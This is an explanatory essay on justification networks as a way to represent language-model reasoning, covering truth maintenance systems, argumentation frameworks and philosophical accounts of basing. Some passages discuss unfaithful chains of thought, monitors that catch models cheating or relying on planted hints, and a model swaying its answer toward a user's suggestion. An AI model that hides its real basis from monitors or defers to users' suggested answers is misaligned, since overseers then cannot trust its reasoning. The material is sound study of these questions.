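# Justification networks as a representation of language model reasoning, and how far they can be recovered from outputs

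## What a model writes before it answers, and what an observer can see

A justification network represents a piece of reasoning as a set of claims, each a single statement that can be true or false, and a set of justifications, each recording which claims together support a conclusion. Researchers build these networks from the text produced by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Some want to find errors in a long argument, which requires only the text. Others want to know why a model reached its answer, which is harder because they also need to know how the text relates to the computation behind it. How much they can learn about this depends on how the models generate text and how much of that text developers let outsiders see.

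### One token at a time

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the next one. The surrounding software attaches that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, and so on until the text is complete. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as a rule. If $S_0$ is the user's input and $M$ is the model, then

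$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means attaching the new token to the end. In practice the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one at random, so the same question can yield different texts on different runs.

During each run of $M$, the input passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer computes a large set of numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer below. At the end of the run, $M$ adds one token to the text. Everything the next run needs must be recoverable from the tokens so far, so Levy and colleagues describe the text as the model's state, meaning the information a process carries forward from one step to the next. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write down intermediate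 results, but might do several sums mentally before writing a single number.

The comparison exaggerates the forgetting a little. Working systems store earlier activations in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. As Levy and colleagues note, the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens. Still, a later step can draw on internal results from earlier positions in the text, including results that no word expresses. The model cannot chain such results together indefinitely, because each one can feed only into higher layers and the number of layers is fixed. To continue the chain, it has to put something into a token and start again from the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore states that standard architectures cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them out. The brief was published by the Frontier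 Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

So on a hard enough problem, some of the work has to pass through the text, but much of it need not. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a simple program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. The program's only record is the list so far: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. To get the next number, it multiplies pairs from the list, adds the products (1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42), and writes 42. The program needs the list to do the calculation, but the list records none of the multiplying and adding, and a different program could have produced the same list. In language models, the unwritten share of the work may also grow with model size. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that a larger model spends more computation on each token, which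 gives more opportunity for reasoning to take place in the activations without appearing in the text.

### Trace, answer and summary

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of reasoning, called the trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Users of earlier models could get something similar by adding "think step by step" to a question, but the result was part of the reply and had to meet the same standards of helpfulness and decorum as any other reply. With reasoning models, as OpenAI describes it, reinforcement learning (training by reward) in effect searches for traces that lead to a high-scoring final answer. Where the reward depends only on that answer, the trace has to help produce a high-scoring one, but nothing in the training requires it to describe the computation accurately or make sense to a reader.

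The final answer is the text meant for the user. The model generates it after the trace, by the same token-by-token process, with the trace as part of its input. The answer often presents the matter afresh. For example, it may give a tidy proof where the trace contains two failed attempts and a check.

Many users now see a third text, the summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The text labelled as thinking is a summary a few lines long: 1071 = 2×462 + 147, then 462 = 3×147 + 21, then 147 = 7×21 + 0, so the answer is 21. The reply then explains the method, Euclid's algorithm. A different model writes the summary from the full trace, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it.

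Google Cloud's *Thinking* defines thought summaries as an abbreviated output of the thinking process, and shows one for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0. The summary describes solving by factoring, checking with the quadratic formula, completing the square, and then substituting −2 back into the equation. In another example, a Gemini model uses 886 thinking tokens on the same equation.

The difference between a trace and its summary matters when extracting a justification network, because a summarizing model can drop an abandoned approach, merge two steps into one, or add a "therefore" that was not in the trace. If a premise is missing from the extracted network, someone who has only the summary cannot tell whether the reasoning model never wrote it or the summarizer left it out.

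### Plausible and faithful explanations

Even a full trace may not show how the model reached its answer. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader, and faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. Suppose a model saw the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 so often in training that it produces 21 from memory, but still writes out Euclid's divisions first. The divisions are correct and prove the result, so the explanation is highly plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model recalled the answer. There are three separate questions: what the text offers in support of 21, what logically supports 21, and what the model relied on. A justification network drawn from the text answers the first and, with some checking of the steps, can also answer the second.

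Levy and colleagues state that traces are not faithful explanations, citing studies in which the text omitted factors that had changed the answer. The Frontier Model Forum grants that nothing guarantees a match with the internal computation, but considers traces often "meaningfully correlated" with the model's high-level reasoning. These positions differ less than they seem to, because a text can fall well short of describing a computation and still help someone predict what the model will do. OpenAI tested this with 13 evaluations in which a second model monitored the first for behavior such as relying on a planted hint or cheating on a task. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. This is good evidence that traces carry information about what a model relied on, but it doesn't show that they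 are complete.

### Six levels of access

How much an observer can learn beyond the text of a single reply depends on what else the observer can obtain. The table lists six levels of access.

| Level of access | What the observer has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The reply to a single prompt | Reading off the reasons offered to the user |
| Answer plus trace | The reply and the full reasoning text before it | Following intermediate claims, checks and abandoned attempts |
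| Many samples | Repeated runs on the same prompt | Counting how often a claim or a conclusion recurs |
| Changed prompts or edited traces | Runs in which the observer has altered the question, or altered the trace and let the model continue from there | Testing whether a change to one step alters what follows |
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gives to each candidate next token | Detecting small shifts that would take a great many samples to see |
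| Activations | The numbers the network computes internally | Comparing the written reasoning with the computation itself |

"Outputs alone" covers the first four levels, where the observer has text from the model, in any amount and under any prompts or edits, but no probabilities or activations. Higher levels do not always include the lower ones. An observer can have thousands of samples without a trace for any of them, and this is now normal with the leading commercial models.

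### What the main providers allow

None of the three large American providers shows its customers the raw trace. Anthropic offers no setting that returns it for any model up to Claude Fable 5.2, and its newer models return a summary only if the customer asks for one. Each reply includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, so the customer's software can send it back to the model on the next turn without anyone reading it. Customers cannot rely on asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, because several of the newer models may refuse. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, describes much the same arrangement of hidden reasoning, optional summaries and encrypted copies. Google's *Gemini thinking* does too, for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

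The companies give commercial and security reasons for keeping raw traces private. Anthropic mentions preventing misuse, and OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reusing encrypted reasoning as safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum argues that if the public could read raw traces, developers would come under pressure to make them presentable, and that a trace trained to look presentable is a worse guide to what the model is doing. This worry is reasonable, but the Forum's founders also have a commercial interest in keeping traces private, and the argument would not obviously rule out showing traces to selected researchers.

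Anyone willing to pay can sample a closed model many times, but some providers restrict the temperature setting. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and researchers who sample repeatedly often vary it to get a wider or narrower spread of answers. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default value, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on. Repeated sampling of a closed model therefore shows how its answers vary only under the provider's chosen conditions. It can also be expensive, because customers pay for all the hidden reasoning tokens, which OpenAI puts at a few hundred to tens of thousands per response.

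An observer can always reword the prompt and start a new run, but these providers do not allow editing a trace. To find out whether step five mattered, an observer would like to keep steps one to four, change the fifth and let the model continue. Anthropic requires customers to return the latest reasoning blocks exactly as the model generated them, and ignores any text that a customer adds to an empty reasoning block. Claude 4.6 and later models also do not support continuing from an answer that the customer has started. Google tells customers who manage the conversation history themselves to send thought blocks back unmodified.

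Some of the newest restrictions also block the reverse experiment, in which the observer keeps the reasoning and changes what came before it. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI discards a stored piece of reasoning if the customer has edited anything before it, such as a web search result. Anthropic's latest models have a similar check, which can return an error.

Token probabilities have also become harder to get for the same models. OpenAI does not supply them while reasoning is on, and customers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model in that guide. They can turn it off on the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, but then the probabilities are for an answer produced without a reasoning trace.

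Reading a model's activations requires its parameters, so the developer must have released them. An observer with suitable hardware can see all six levels of such an open-weight model. OpenAI has released some open-weight models, called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that these models put their raw trace in a separate channel of the output, which OpenAI's hosted models do not offer. Companies that host open-weight models can also pass the reasoning on. For example, Fireworks AI returns it as readable text and has customers send it back in the same form. To compare its own models with others whose full traces it could read, OpenAI used Kimi K2 Thinking, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that predates the present restrictions.

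Outside researchers who need to see or edit full traces therefore work mostly with open-weight models. Applying their findings to a closed model requires assuming that its hidden trace relates to its computation in roughly the same way, and outsiders have little means of testing that.

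## Claims, justifications and the networks they form

Suppose someone asks whether they can return a book today and gets this reply: "The library is closed. Today is a public holiday, and the library closes on public holidays. Today is also Monday, and the library closes on Mondays." The reply contains five claims:

- C1: today is a public holiday
- C2: the library closes on public holidays
- C3: today is Monday
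- C4: the library closes on Mondays
- C: the library is closed

C1 and C2 together are enough to establish C. C3 and C4 would establish it too, even if there were no holiday.

A justification network records this with a set of claims $V$ and a set of justifications $J$. Each justification is a pair $(S, c)$, where $S$ is a set of claims from $V$ and $c$ is the claim that they jointly support. For the library,

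$$J = \{(\{C1, C2\}, C),\ (\{C3, C4\}, C)\}$$

We can find what follows from the claims someone accepts by looking for a justification whose premises are all among them, adding its conclusion to the set, and repeating until there are no new conclusions to add. Someone who accepts C2, C3 and C4 still reaches C, but someone who accepts only C1 and C4 does not, because no justification has just those premises.

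Logicians use the same structure under other names. *A Formal Theory of Justifications* (Denecker, Brewka and Strass) writes each pair as a rule, $c \leftarrow S$, and calls $S$ a "case" of $c$. It uses the word "justification" for a larger structure, a graph with one case chosen for each claim that needs support. *Advances in Justification Theory* (Marynissen, 2022) gives the example of an apple that is tasty because it is sweet and has a good shape, and has a good shape because it is firm and has no spots. In the terms used here, that is a network with two justifications.

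The pair $(S, c)$ does not record how strongly $S$ supports $c$. C1 and C2 entail C, but if C2 were only "the library usually closes on public holidays", they would make C likely without guaranteeing it. Nor does a justification imply that anyone should believe the claims in it. The philosopher Selim Berker points out that "I will live forever" supports "I will live for two hundred more years", although nobody has good grounds for believing either. In *Coherentism via Graphs* (2015), Berker therefore distinguishes whether one belief supports another from whether justification passes between them, which requires a justified belief to start from. A network can accurately record someone's argument even if every claim in it is false.

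### What plain arrows leave out

Many different arguments look the same as the library argument if each is drawn in the obvious way, with an arrow from each premise to C. In one, C needs all four premises at once. In another, each premise is enough alone. In a third, C1 and C3 are enough together, as are C2 and C4. Even excluding justifications that merely add premises to a smaller one, 114 different sets of justifications produce this drawing.

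The three arguments differ in what happens when a premise is false. If C1 is false, C is still supported in the original argument but not in the version that needs all four premises. If C1 and C3 are both false, C is no longer supported in the original argument but still is in the version where each premise is enough alone.

Berker names the two basic patterns of support after the shapes they make when drawn. In v-support, several beliefs each support another independently, as a belief in P and a belief in Q each support a belief in "P or Q". Berker also calls this overdetermined support, meaning that there is more than one sufficient set of reasons. In y-support, several beliefs support another together, as "P" and "if P then Q" support "Q". The library network combines the two patterns, with two y-shaped pairs each independently supporting C.

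A drawing that includes y-support is a directed hypergraph, in which a single edge can start from several nodes, rather than an ordinary directed graph. Ordinary arrows can still represent it if one adds a small node for each justification. Arrows then run from C1 and C2 to the first added node, from C3 and C4 to the second, and from both added nodes to C.

To simplify, philosophers have often replaced several supporting beliefs with one belief in their conjunction. Berker objects that this erases the difference between v-support and y-support. Merging all four library premises would hide that they form two pairs. Merging each pair separately would keep the pairs distinct, but C1 would no longer have its own node. If the same reply then used C1 to show that the post office was closed, the drawing would not show that the two conclusions share a premise.

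### Retracting a premise

AI researchers in the 1970s had a practical reason to store justifications. A program that solves problems by making assumptions sometimes has to withdraw one, along with the conclusions that depend on it. A truth maintenance system records every inference the program sends it and uses these records to determine which claims currently hold.

Jon Doyle published an influential truth maintenance system in 1979. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a simplified formal account of it. Every claim is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed, which is different from believing it is false). Each recorded reason is a triple $(I, O, c)$, which requires $c$ to be in when all the claims in $I$ are in and all those in $O$ are out. A justification $(S, c)$ is the special case where $O$ is empty.

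For the library, the system would store these reasons:

$$(\{\}, \{\}, C1),\quad (\{\}, \{\}, C2),\quad (\{\}, \{\}, C3),\quad (\{\}, \{\}, C4)$$

$$(\{C1, C2\}, \{\}, C),\quad (\{C3, C4\}, \{\}, C)$$

The first four reasons have no conditions, so they make C1 to C4 basic premises. Suppose today turns out not to be a public holiday. The program deletes the reason for C1, and C1 goes out. The reason that depended on C1 and C2 no longer applies, but C3 and C4 are still in, so C stays in. If the program then deletes the reason for either C3 or C4, C goes out.

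The list $O$ lets a program accept a claim by default. Suppose the system also stores $(\{\}, \{C\}, \text{"the library is open"})$. This reason has no effect while C is in. When C1 and C3 have both gone, C goes out and "the library is open" comes in, without anyone adding a new reason for it. But if one claim holds unless a second does, and the second holds unless the first does, there are two acceptable states and the system has to choose between them. According to Doyle, an update without such defaults takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of claims mentioned in the reasons. With them, the time can grow exponentially in a typical system.

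In Doyle's 1979 system, the recorded reasons determine what the system believes. Doyle describes a later system, built with Michael Wellman, that consults its recorded reasons only when this seems convenient. The difference matters for language models because deleting C1 from a network extracted from a model's trace does nothing to the model.

Johan de Kleer found Doyle's design frustrating for work that involved comparing alternatives, because it could hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, instead attached to each claim a label listing the sets of assumptions from which the claim follows. De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an environment, and requires four things of a label:

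- Every environment in it is consistent.
- The claim follows from every environment in it, given the recorded justifications.
- Every consistent environment from which the claim follows either is in the label or contains one that is.
- No environment in it contains another.

If C1 to C4 are all assumptions, the label of C1 is just {C1}, and likewise for the others. To label C, take each justification in turn and combine one environment from the label of each premise. The first justification gives {C1, C2} and the second gives {C3, C4}. The set {C1, C2, C3} would also be enough for C, but it contains {C1, C2}, so the last condition keeps it out. The label of C is therefore

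$$\{\{C1, C2\},\ \{C3, C4\}\}$$

The four assumptions have sixteen possible combinations, including the empty one, and C follows from seven of them. The label covers all seven with two sets. To check whether C holds under a combination, the program only needs to test whether that combination contains either set.

Labels trace a claim back further than its immediate justifications do. Suppose C1 is a conclusion from two other claims, "the calendar marks today as a public holiday" and "the calendar is accurate", rather than an assumption. The justification for C is still ({C1, C2}, C), but the first set in C's label now consists of the two calendar claims and C2.

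De Kleer's system can also continue reasoning when assumptions conflict. Suppose the country has no public holidays on Mondays, so C1 and C3 cannot both be true. If both are assumptions, Doyle's system has to drop one. De Kleer's system records {C1, C3} as a "nogood", an inconsistent set, and excludes every environment that contains both. The label of C stays the same, because neither of its sets contains both. Someone who knows that it's either a holiday or a Monday, but not which, can still conclude the library is closed.

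The drawback is that $n$ assumptions allow up to $2^n$ combinations. De Kleer recommends the system for tasks that require many or all solutions, and notes that making it look for fewer takes extra work. A label also lists only the sets of assumptions that would be enough for the conclusion. It does not show which set a particular reasoner used, and deleting C1 to see whether C still holds does not show this either.

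### Attacks and defence

The networks described so far contain only support, but written reasoning also contains many objections. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a simple way to represent them, using a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. The framework ignores what is inside each argument.

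In Dung's example, two people from warring countries disagree about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first speaker says the second speaker's government refuses to recognize the first speaker's (argument $i_1$). The second replies that the first speaker's government refuses recognition too ($a$). These arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government ($i_2$), which would justify refusing to recognize it. This attacks $a$, and nothing attacks $i_2$.

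Dung calls a set of arguments conflict-free if no member attacks another. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set $S$ if $S$ defends it, meaning that some member of $S$ attacks each of its attackers:

$$\text{for every } B \text{ that attacks } A, \text{ some } D \in S \text{ attacks } B$$

A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Before the last remark, {$i_1$} and {$a$} are both admissible because each argument attacks the other, so the dispute is deadlocked. Once $i_2$ is added, {$a$} is no longer admissible, since $a$ does not attack $i_2$. The largest admissible set is now {$i_1$, $i_2$}, in which $i_2$, the terrorism argument, defends $i_1$ by attacking $a$. This result depends on accepting that $i_2$ is a good argument, which the framework assumes.

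In a justification network, attacks run between claims. The full network consists of $V$, $J$ and a set $R$ of pairs $(b, a)$, each meaning that claim $b$ attacks claim $a$. The effect of an attack depends on which claim it targets. "The government moved the holiday to Friday" attacks C1, but C still has its other pair of premises. "The library's lights are on and people are going in" attacks C itself, so it counts against the conclusion however many justifications C has. An objection to an inference can usually be expressed as an attack on a claim too. For example, someone who doubts that a holiday would close this library can attack C2.

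Denecker and colleagues show that attacks can also take the form of justifications. For each attacker $b$ of a claim $a$, they add a justification in which $b$ supports "not $a$". They then add one for $a$ itself, in which the rejections of all its attackers are joint premises. If $a$ has two attackers, $b_1$ and $b_2$, this gives

$$(\{b_1\}, \text{not } a),\quad (\{b_2\}, \text{not } a),\quad (\{\text{not } b_1, \text{not } b_2\}, a)$$

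Either attacker is enough to defeat $a$, but $a$ stands only if both fail. Plain arrows would blur this as well.

### Where support ends

In the library network, C rests on C1 to C4, which have no justifications of their own. One could ask for reasons for these four claims, then for reasons for those reasons, and so on. Philosophers call this the regress of justification, and disagree about how it ends.

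Foundationalists hold that a chain of justification ends in basic beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that basic beliefs have a positive status, such as being justified, that does not depend on any other belief, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately depend on them. Berker distinguishes three versions. In one, basic beliefs justify themselves. In another, they need no justification but can still justify other beliefs. In the third, something other than a belief justifies them, such as the experience of seeing a notice on the library door. A basic belief may also have incoming arrows, since *The Structure of Justification* allows a basic belief to have additional justification from other beliefs.

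Coherentists deny that all justified beliefs rest on such a foundation. In the image of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs support one another like the poles of a tepee. The standard objection is that this amounts to arguing in a circle. (Infinitists, a smaller group, hold that the chain of reasons never ends.)

Berker defends coherentism but agrees that a simple circle justifies nothing. Suppose that P supports Q, Q supports R and R supports P, each on its own. If "not Q" also supports "not P" whenever P supports Q, then "not P" supports "not R", which supports "not Q", which supports "not P". Someone who believed all three negations would then have just as good a circle as someone who believed P, Q and R. Whatever justifies a set of beliefs should surely not justify their negations equally well.

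According to Berker, coherentists usually have a different structure in mind, in which any two of three beliefs together support the third:

$$(\{b_1, b_2\}, b_3),\quad (\{b_1, b_3\}, b_2),\quad (\{b_2, b_3\}, b_1)$$

For example, given Ohm's law, any two of these claims about a circuit support the third: the voltage is 6 volts, the current is 2 amperes, and the resistance is 3 ohms. The claims still form loops, but each belief gives only part of the support for the next. The argument from negations fails because the resistance could still be 3 ohms even if the voltage is not 6 volts and the current is not 2 amperes. Plain arrows cannot express this defense because they do not distinguish partial from full support.

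However, Berker shows with a counterexample that the structure is not enough to justify beliefs. The example uses three conjunctions, "P and Q", "Q and R" and "R and P". Any two of them entail the third, whatever P, Q and R are. If P is "I will live forever", Q is "there are infinitely many primes" and R is "my son's favorite color is red", the three conjunctions support one another but give no reason to expect eternal life. Berker thinks the best remedy is to include tensions between beliefs as well as support, but does not develop the idea in that essay. Dung's attacks are one existing way to represent such tensions, though they would need more structure for this purpose.

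Coherentists also have to explain why sensory experience can support beliefs. If it can do so without needing support itself, it looks like a foundation. Berker again appeals to joint support. The experience of seeing a red wall supports "the wall is red" only together with another belief, such as that the lighting is normal, and that belief needs support too. So the experience contributes to the network without ending the regress.

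Foundationalists and coherentists can therefore agree on the claims and the justifications between them, and disagree only about which structures make a claim worth believing. Denecker and colleagues separate these matters in their formal theory, where different methods for evaluating endless chains of support can be applied to the same set of rules. Suppose a network contains only "today is Monday" and "yesterday was Sunday", each supporting the other. One method evaluates a claim only by its immediate premises, so both claims can be accepted together. Another classifies both as unknown. Two others disallow circular support, so both claims are false.

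Doyle's system can store circular sets of reasons, such as the two about Sunday and Monday, and Doyle remarks that most problems produce them naturally. But a claim can be "in" only if a noncircular chain of reasons supports it, so both of these claims would be "out" until something else supported one of them.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman criticized this approach to changing beliefs because people rarely remember why they came to believe something, and often go on believing it after the original evidence has been discredited. Harman thought they were entitled to, unless they had a special reason to stop. On that view, someone who has learned that today is neither a holiday nor a Monday may go on believing that the library is closed until something counts against it. Doyle replies that this can be represented by adding a reason under which C holds unless someone has directly challenged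 it. The reply works formally, but it allows almost any belief to count as having a reason.

### Loops and the order of writing

Networks drawn from a trace rarely contain loops, but this may be only because the model wrote one statement after another. Two claims can support each other even when a trace states the support in only one direction. For example, one trace may contain "yesterday was Sunday, so today is Monday", and another "today is Monday, so yesterday was Sunday".

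If statements are numbered in the order they appear, and a justification is drawn only when all its premises come before its conclusion, then every arrow leads from a lower number to a higher one. No path can return to its starting point, even if the claims support one another in every direction. The claims at the start of such a network are therefore just the ones the model wrote first. They shouldn't be read as the model's foundations, because there may be support for them that it never wrote down.

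A loop can still appear if the trace contains the same claim twice. Suppose the reasoning goes from Sunday to Monday and later from Monday back to Sunday. This creates a loop if both mentions of Sunday share a node, but not if each has its own.

A reply can also state its conclusion before its premises, as the reply about the library does with C. Its stated network still contains ({C1, C2}, C) and ({C3, C4}, C), because the reply presents those premises as support for C, although annotation schemes differ in how they record such backward links. An influence network of the same reply records how earlier steps affect later ones, so it cannot contain those links. A language model generates each token from the text before it, so the sentences about the holiday and about Monday came too late to affect the words "the library is closed". If the model relied on either fact when writing those words,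 it did so before stating that fact in the reply.

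## What it means for a model to hold a conclusion for a reason

Suppose Ana and Ben both know that today is a public holiday and that the library closes on public holidays. Both believe that the library is closed. Ana worked this out from the two facts, but Ben never put them together and believes it because of a horoscope. Both have good reasons available for the belief, which philosophers call propositional justification. Only Ana believes it because of those reasons, which is called doxastic justification. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, calls a belief like Ben's merely justifiable and one like Ana's justified.

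Ben's belief lacks the right basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines this as the relation between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. The library's justification network cannot represent the difference between Ana and Ben because it has the same claims and the same justification for both.

People can also base beliefs on bad reasons. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Bobby, who expects to see an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so, and Jessie, whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head. Bobby has a reason for his belief, while Jessie's lesion explains her beliefs without being her reason for them. In a language model, a quirk of training or a stray word in the prompt might likewise explain an answer without being a reason for it. Philosophers disagree about what else is required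 for something to count as a reason.

### Reasons as causes

Most accounts of basing start from causes. In the simplest version, a belief is based on a reason if the reason caused the belief or now sustains it. But a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way, through what philosophers call a deviant causal chain. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone is rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia, drops a cup of tea and scalds their leg. The belief "I see Sylvia" helped cause the belief "my leg hurts", but nobody would offer it as evidence that the leg hurts.

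The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to exclude such chains. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which rules out Sylvia's case because the pain comes between the sighting and the belief. He also requires that the reasons together be enough to sustain the belief if all its other direct causes were removed. A drawback is that if Sally infers $q$ from $p$, and then $t$ from $q$, her belief in $t$ does not rest on $p$. McCain replies that it still depends on $p$. Ru Ye instead requires that the reason cause the belief because the person thinks it supports the belief. John Turri requires that the way the reason causes the belief display one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern.

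For a language model, the candidate reasons would include statements in the prompt, earlier steps in the trace, and internal states that represent some claim. Removing a step and regenerating the rest can show whether the step had an effect, but that doesn't by itself show that the model used it as a reason. The step "91 = 7 × 13" might help a model only because the extra tokens give it more computation before it answers. To test this, an observer could replace the step with irrelevant text of the same length, or with a different equation, and check whether the answer changes as the new content would warrant. Following Turri, the observer would also look for the same pattern with other numbers, because one case is not enough to establish a habit.

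McCain's requirement of directness fits language models poorly because all the earlier text is available to the model at each step. This means $p$ can affect $t$ directly even if the trace uses $p$ only to derive $q$.

### Backup reasons

Keith Lehrer objected that a belief can rest on a reason that does not cause it. In his example, a lawyer's client is accused of eight murders, and the evidence for seven of them is strong. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that shows the same thing. But everyone, including the lawyer, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found. The argument alone could not overcome that desire, so the lawyer keeps believing in the client's innocence of the eighth murder only because of the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could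 still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because someone who believes something solely because of the cards does not seem justified in believing it.

Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer example with a counterfactual account. On this account, a belief can also rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent and the person had still held both the reason and the belief. Joseph Tolliver replied with a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. If she had held both beliefs without measuring the length, her belief about the period could have supported her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, even though she inferred the period from the length. A defender can answer that the student would have to make a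 new inference to get from period to length, and that the account should exclude such cases.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a simpler alternative, the dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. This account has trouble with overdetermination. If Ana has two reasons for a belief and each is enough alone, losing either one would leave her belief unchanged, so the account seems to imply that it rests on neither. A causal account can count both reasons, provided both actually help cause the belief.

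These accounts disagree about a model that remembers that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21 but writes out Euclid's divisions anyway. If the divisions had no effect on the answer, a causal account does not count them among the model's reasons. Swain's account does count them if they would have produced 21 had the model not remembered it. That seems too broad as a description of how this answer came about, though it would help someone predict what happens when the model's memory fails. Swain's condition is hard to test from outputs alone because the observer cannot switch off the memory. Asking about numbers too obscure to have been memorized shows whether the model can use Euclid's method, but not whether it would have used it for 1071 and 462.

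### Endorsed reasons

On doxastic accounts, basing depends on what the person thinks of the reason. Ana's belief rests on the holiday if she takes the holiday to be a good reason for it, whatever caused the belief. One objection is that young children seem to believe things for reasons without having the concept of evidence. A defender can require only some awareness that the reason supports the belief, even if the person can't put it into words. Another objection is that people may believe things for reasons they are unaware of.

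A more serious objection is that people can adopt reasons after the fact. Ezekiel, a cult member, believes whatever the leader says. One day the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be absurd to conclude that his belief about the price of bread now rests on his belief in God. Korcz (2000) answers that the endorsement must arise from the reason and the belief it concerns, whereas Ezekiel's arises from the leader's say-so. On Korcz's theory, a belief can rest on a reason either through such an endorsement or through ordinary causation. Critics find the combination ad hoc, but Korcz's defenders can point out that people take account of evidence in both ways.

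We can easily ask a model which reasons it endorses, but it is much harder to justify giving its answer any weight. If the model agrees just as readily with a bad reason that the user suggests for its answer, its endorsements are like Ezekiel's. Bondy mentions another account, which appeals to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. Applied to a language model, this account would make the stated reasons the basis more or less by definition, so no explanation the model gave could be unfaithful. An explanation given after an answer cannot have produced it, but may help sustain it, for example by affecting whether the model sticks to 21 when the user challenges it.

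### Three answers to "why?"

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, and adds that a teacher says it is. The model replies, "Incidentally, 91 is 7 times 13. Its digits add up to 10, which is even, so 91 is composite." Suppose the model also nearly always says that 91 is not composite when the user doesn't mention the teacher.

- The stated network contains a justification from the digit sum to the conclusion, because the reply says "so".
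- The logically valid network leaves that justification out. The digits of 13 also have an even sum, and 13 is prime. It contains a justification from 91 = 7 × 13, which the reply mentions only in passing.
- The basis, meaning whatever led the model to its conclusion, includes the teacher's remark, which appears in neither network.

Only the basis had to be found by comparing runs, and the comparison doesn't show whether the remark was a reason for the model's answer or merely a cause of it. If the model changes its answer when the remark comes from a teacher but not when it comes from a four-year-old who is guessing, it is treating the remark somewhat like evidence. If it follows any opinion in the prompt, even one chosen by a coin toss, the remark is closer to a mere cause, like Jessie's lesion.

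The stated and valid networks could also agree with each other but differ from the basis. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer imagines a "debasing demon" that leaves a person's beliefs true and their reasons adequate, but secretly makes the beliefs rest on bad reasons. Similarly, a trace could contain only true claims and valid steps and still misrepresent the basis for the model's conclusion.

### Explaining the answer and explaining the model

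Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues from two experiments that language models lack proper basing. In one, a model suggested ways to make programs run faster. For a program called jacobi-2d, it recommended vectorization, which processes several values at once, and predicted fewer cache misses, which are delays in fetching data. The program did run faster, but for a different reason. Overall, 41% of the model's hypotheses matched the measurements, while its actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often. In the other experiment, which involved choosing settings for training a neural network, 90% of the explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of the actions worked. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training and limited the size of the updates, after which the error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

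These results show that a model's explanation can be good when its action fails, or bad when its action succeeds. The actions may still have been based on the explanations, because a false belief can be someone's reason for acting. The model may have recommended vectorization because it expected fewer cache misses, and it may have limited the updates because of its correct diagnosis. Chacón Sartori compared the explanations with the behavior of the programs and the neural network being trained, but testing whether a recommendation was based on an explanation would require changing the explanation and seeing whether the recommendation changed.

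An explanation can therefore be right about its subject without describing the model, as with Euclid's divisions when the model has recalled 21 from memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for explanations of a model. A behaviorally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, while an explanatorily faithful one also matches its activations layer by layer. Euclid's algorithm is behaviorally faithful to any model that always finds the right greatest common divisor, including one that has memorized a long list of them.

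A written chain of thought can be part of the mechanism that produces an answer, because each step is an input to later ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify reading a chain of thought as a system-level explanation, which covers the neural network and the software around it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "reason logging", which would link a system's earlier attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, to the later ones they helped form. "Mechanism logging" would record the internal processes responsible. Chalmers thinks an account of the algorithm may predict behavior better but still leave out why the system acted as it did. Chains of thought might serve as a rough log, but Chalmers thinks they are often unfaithful and probably very incomplete.

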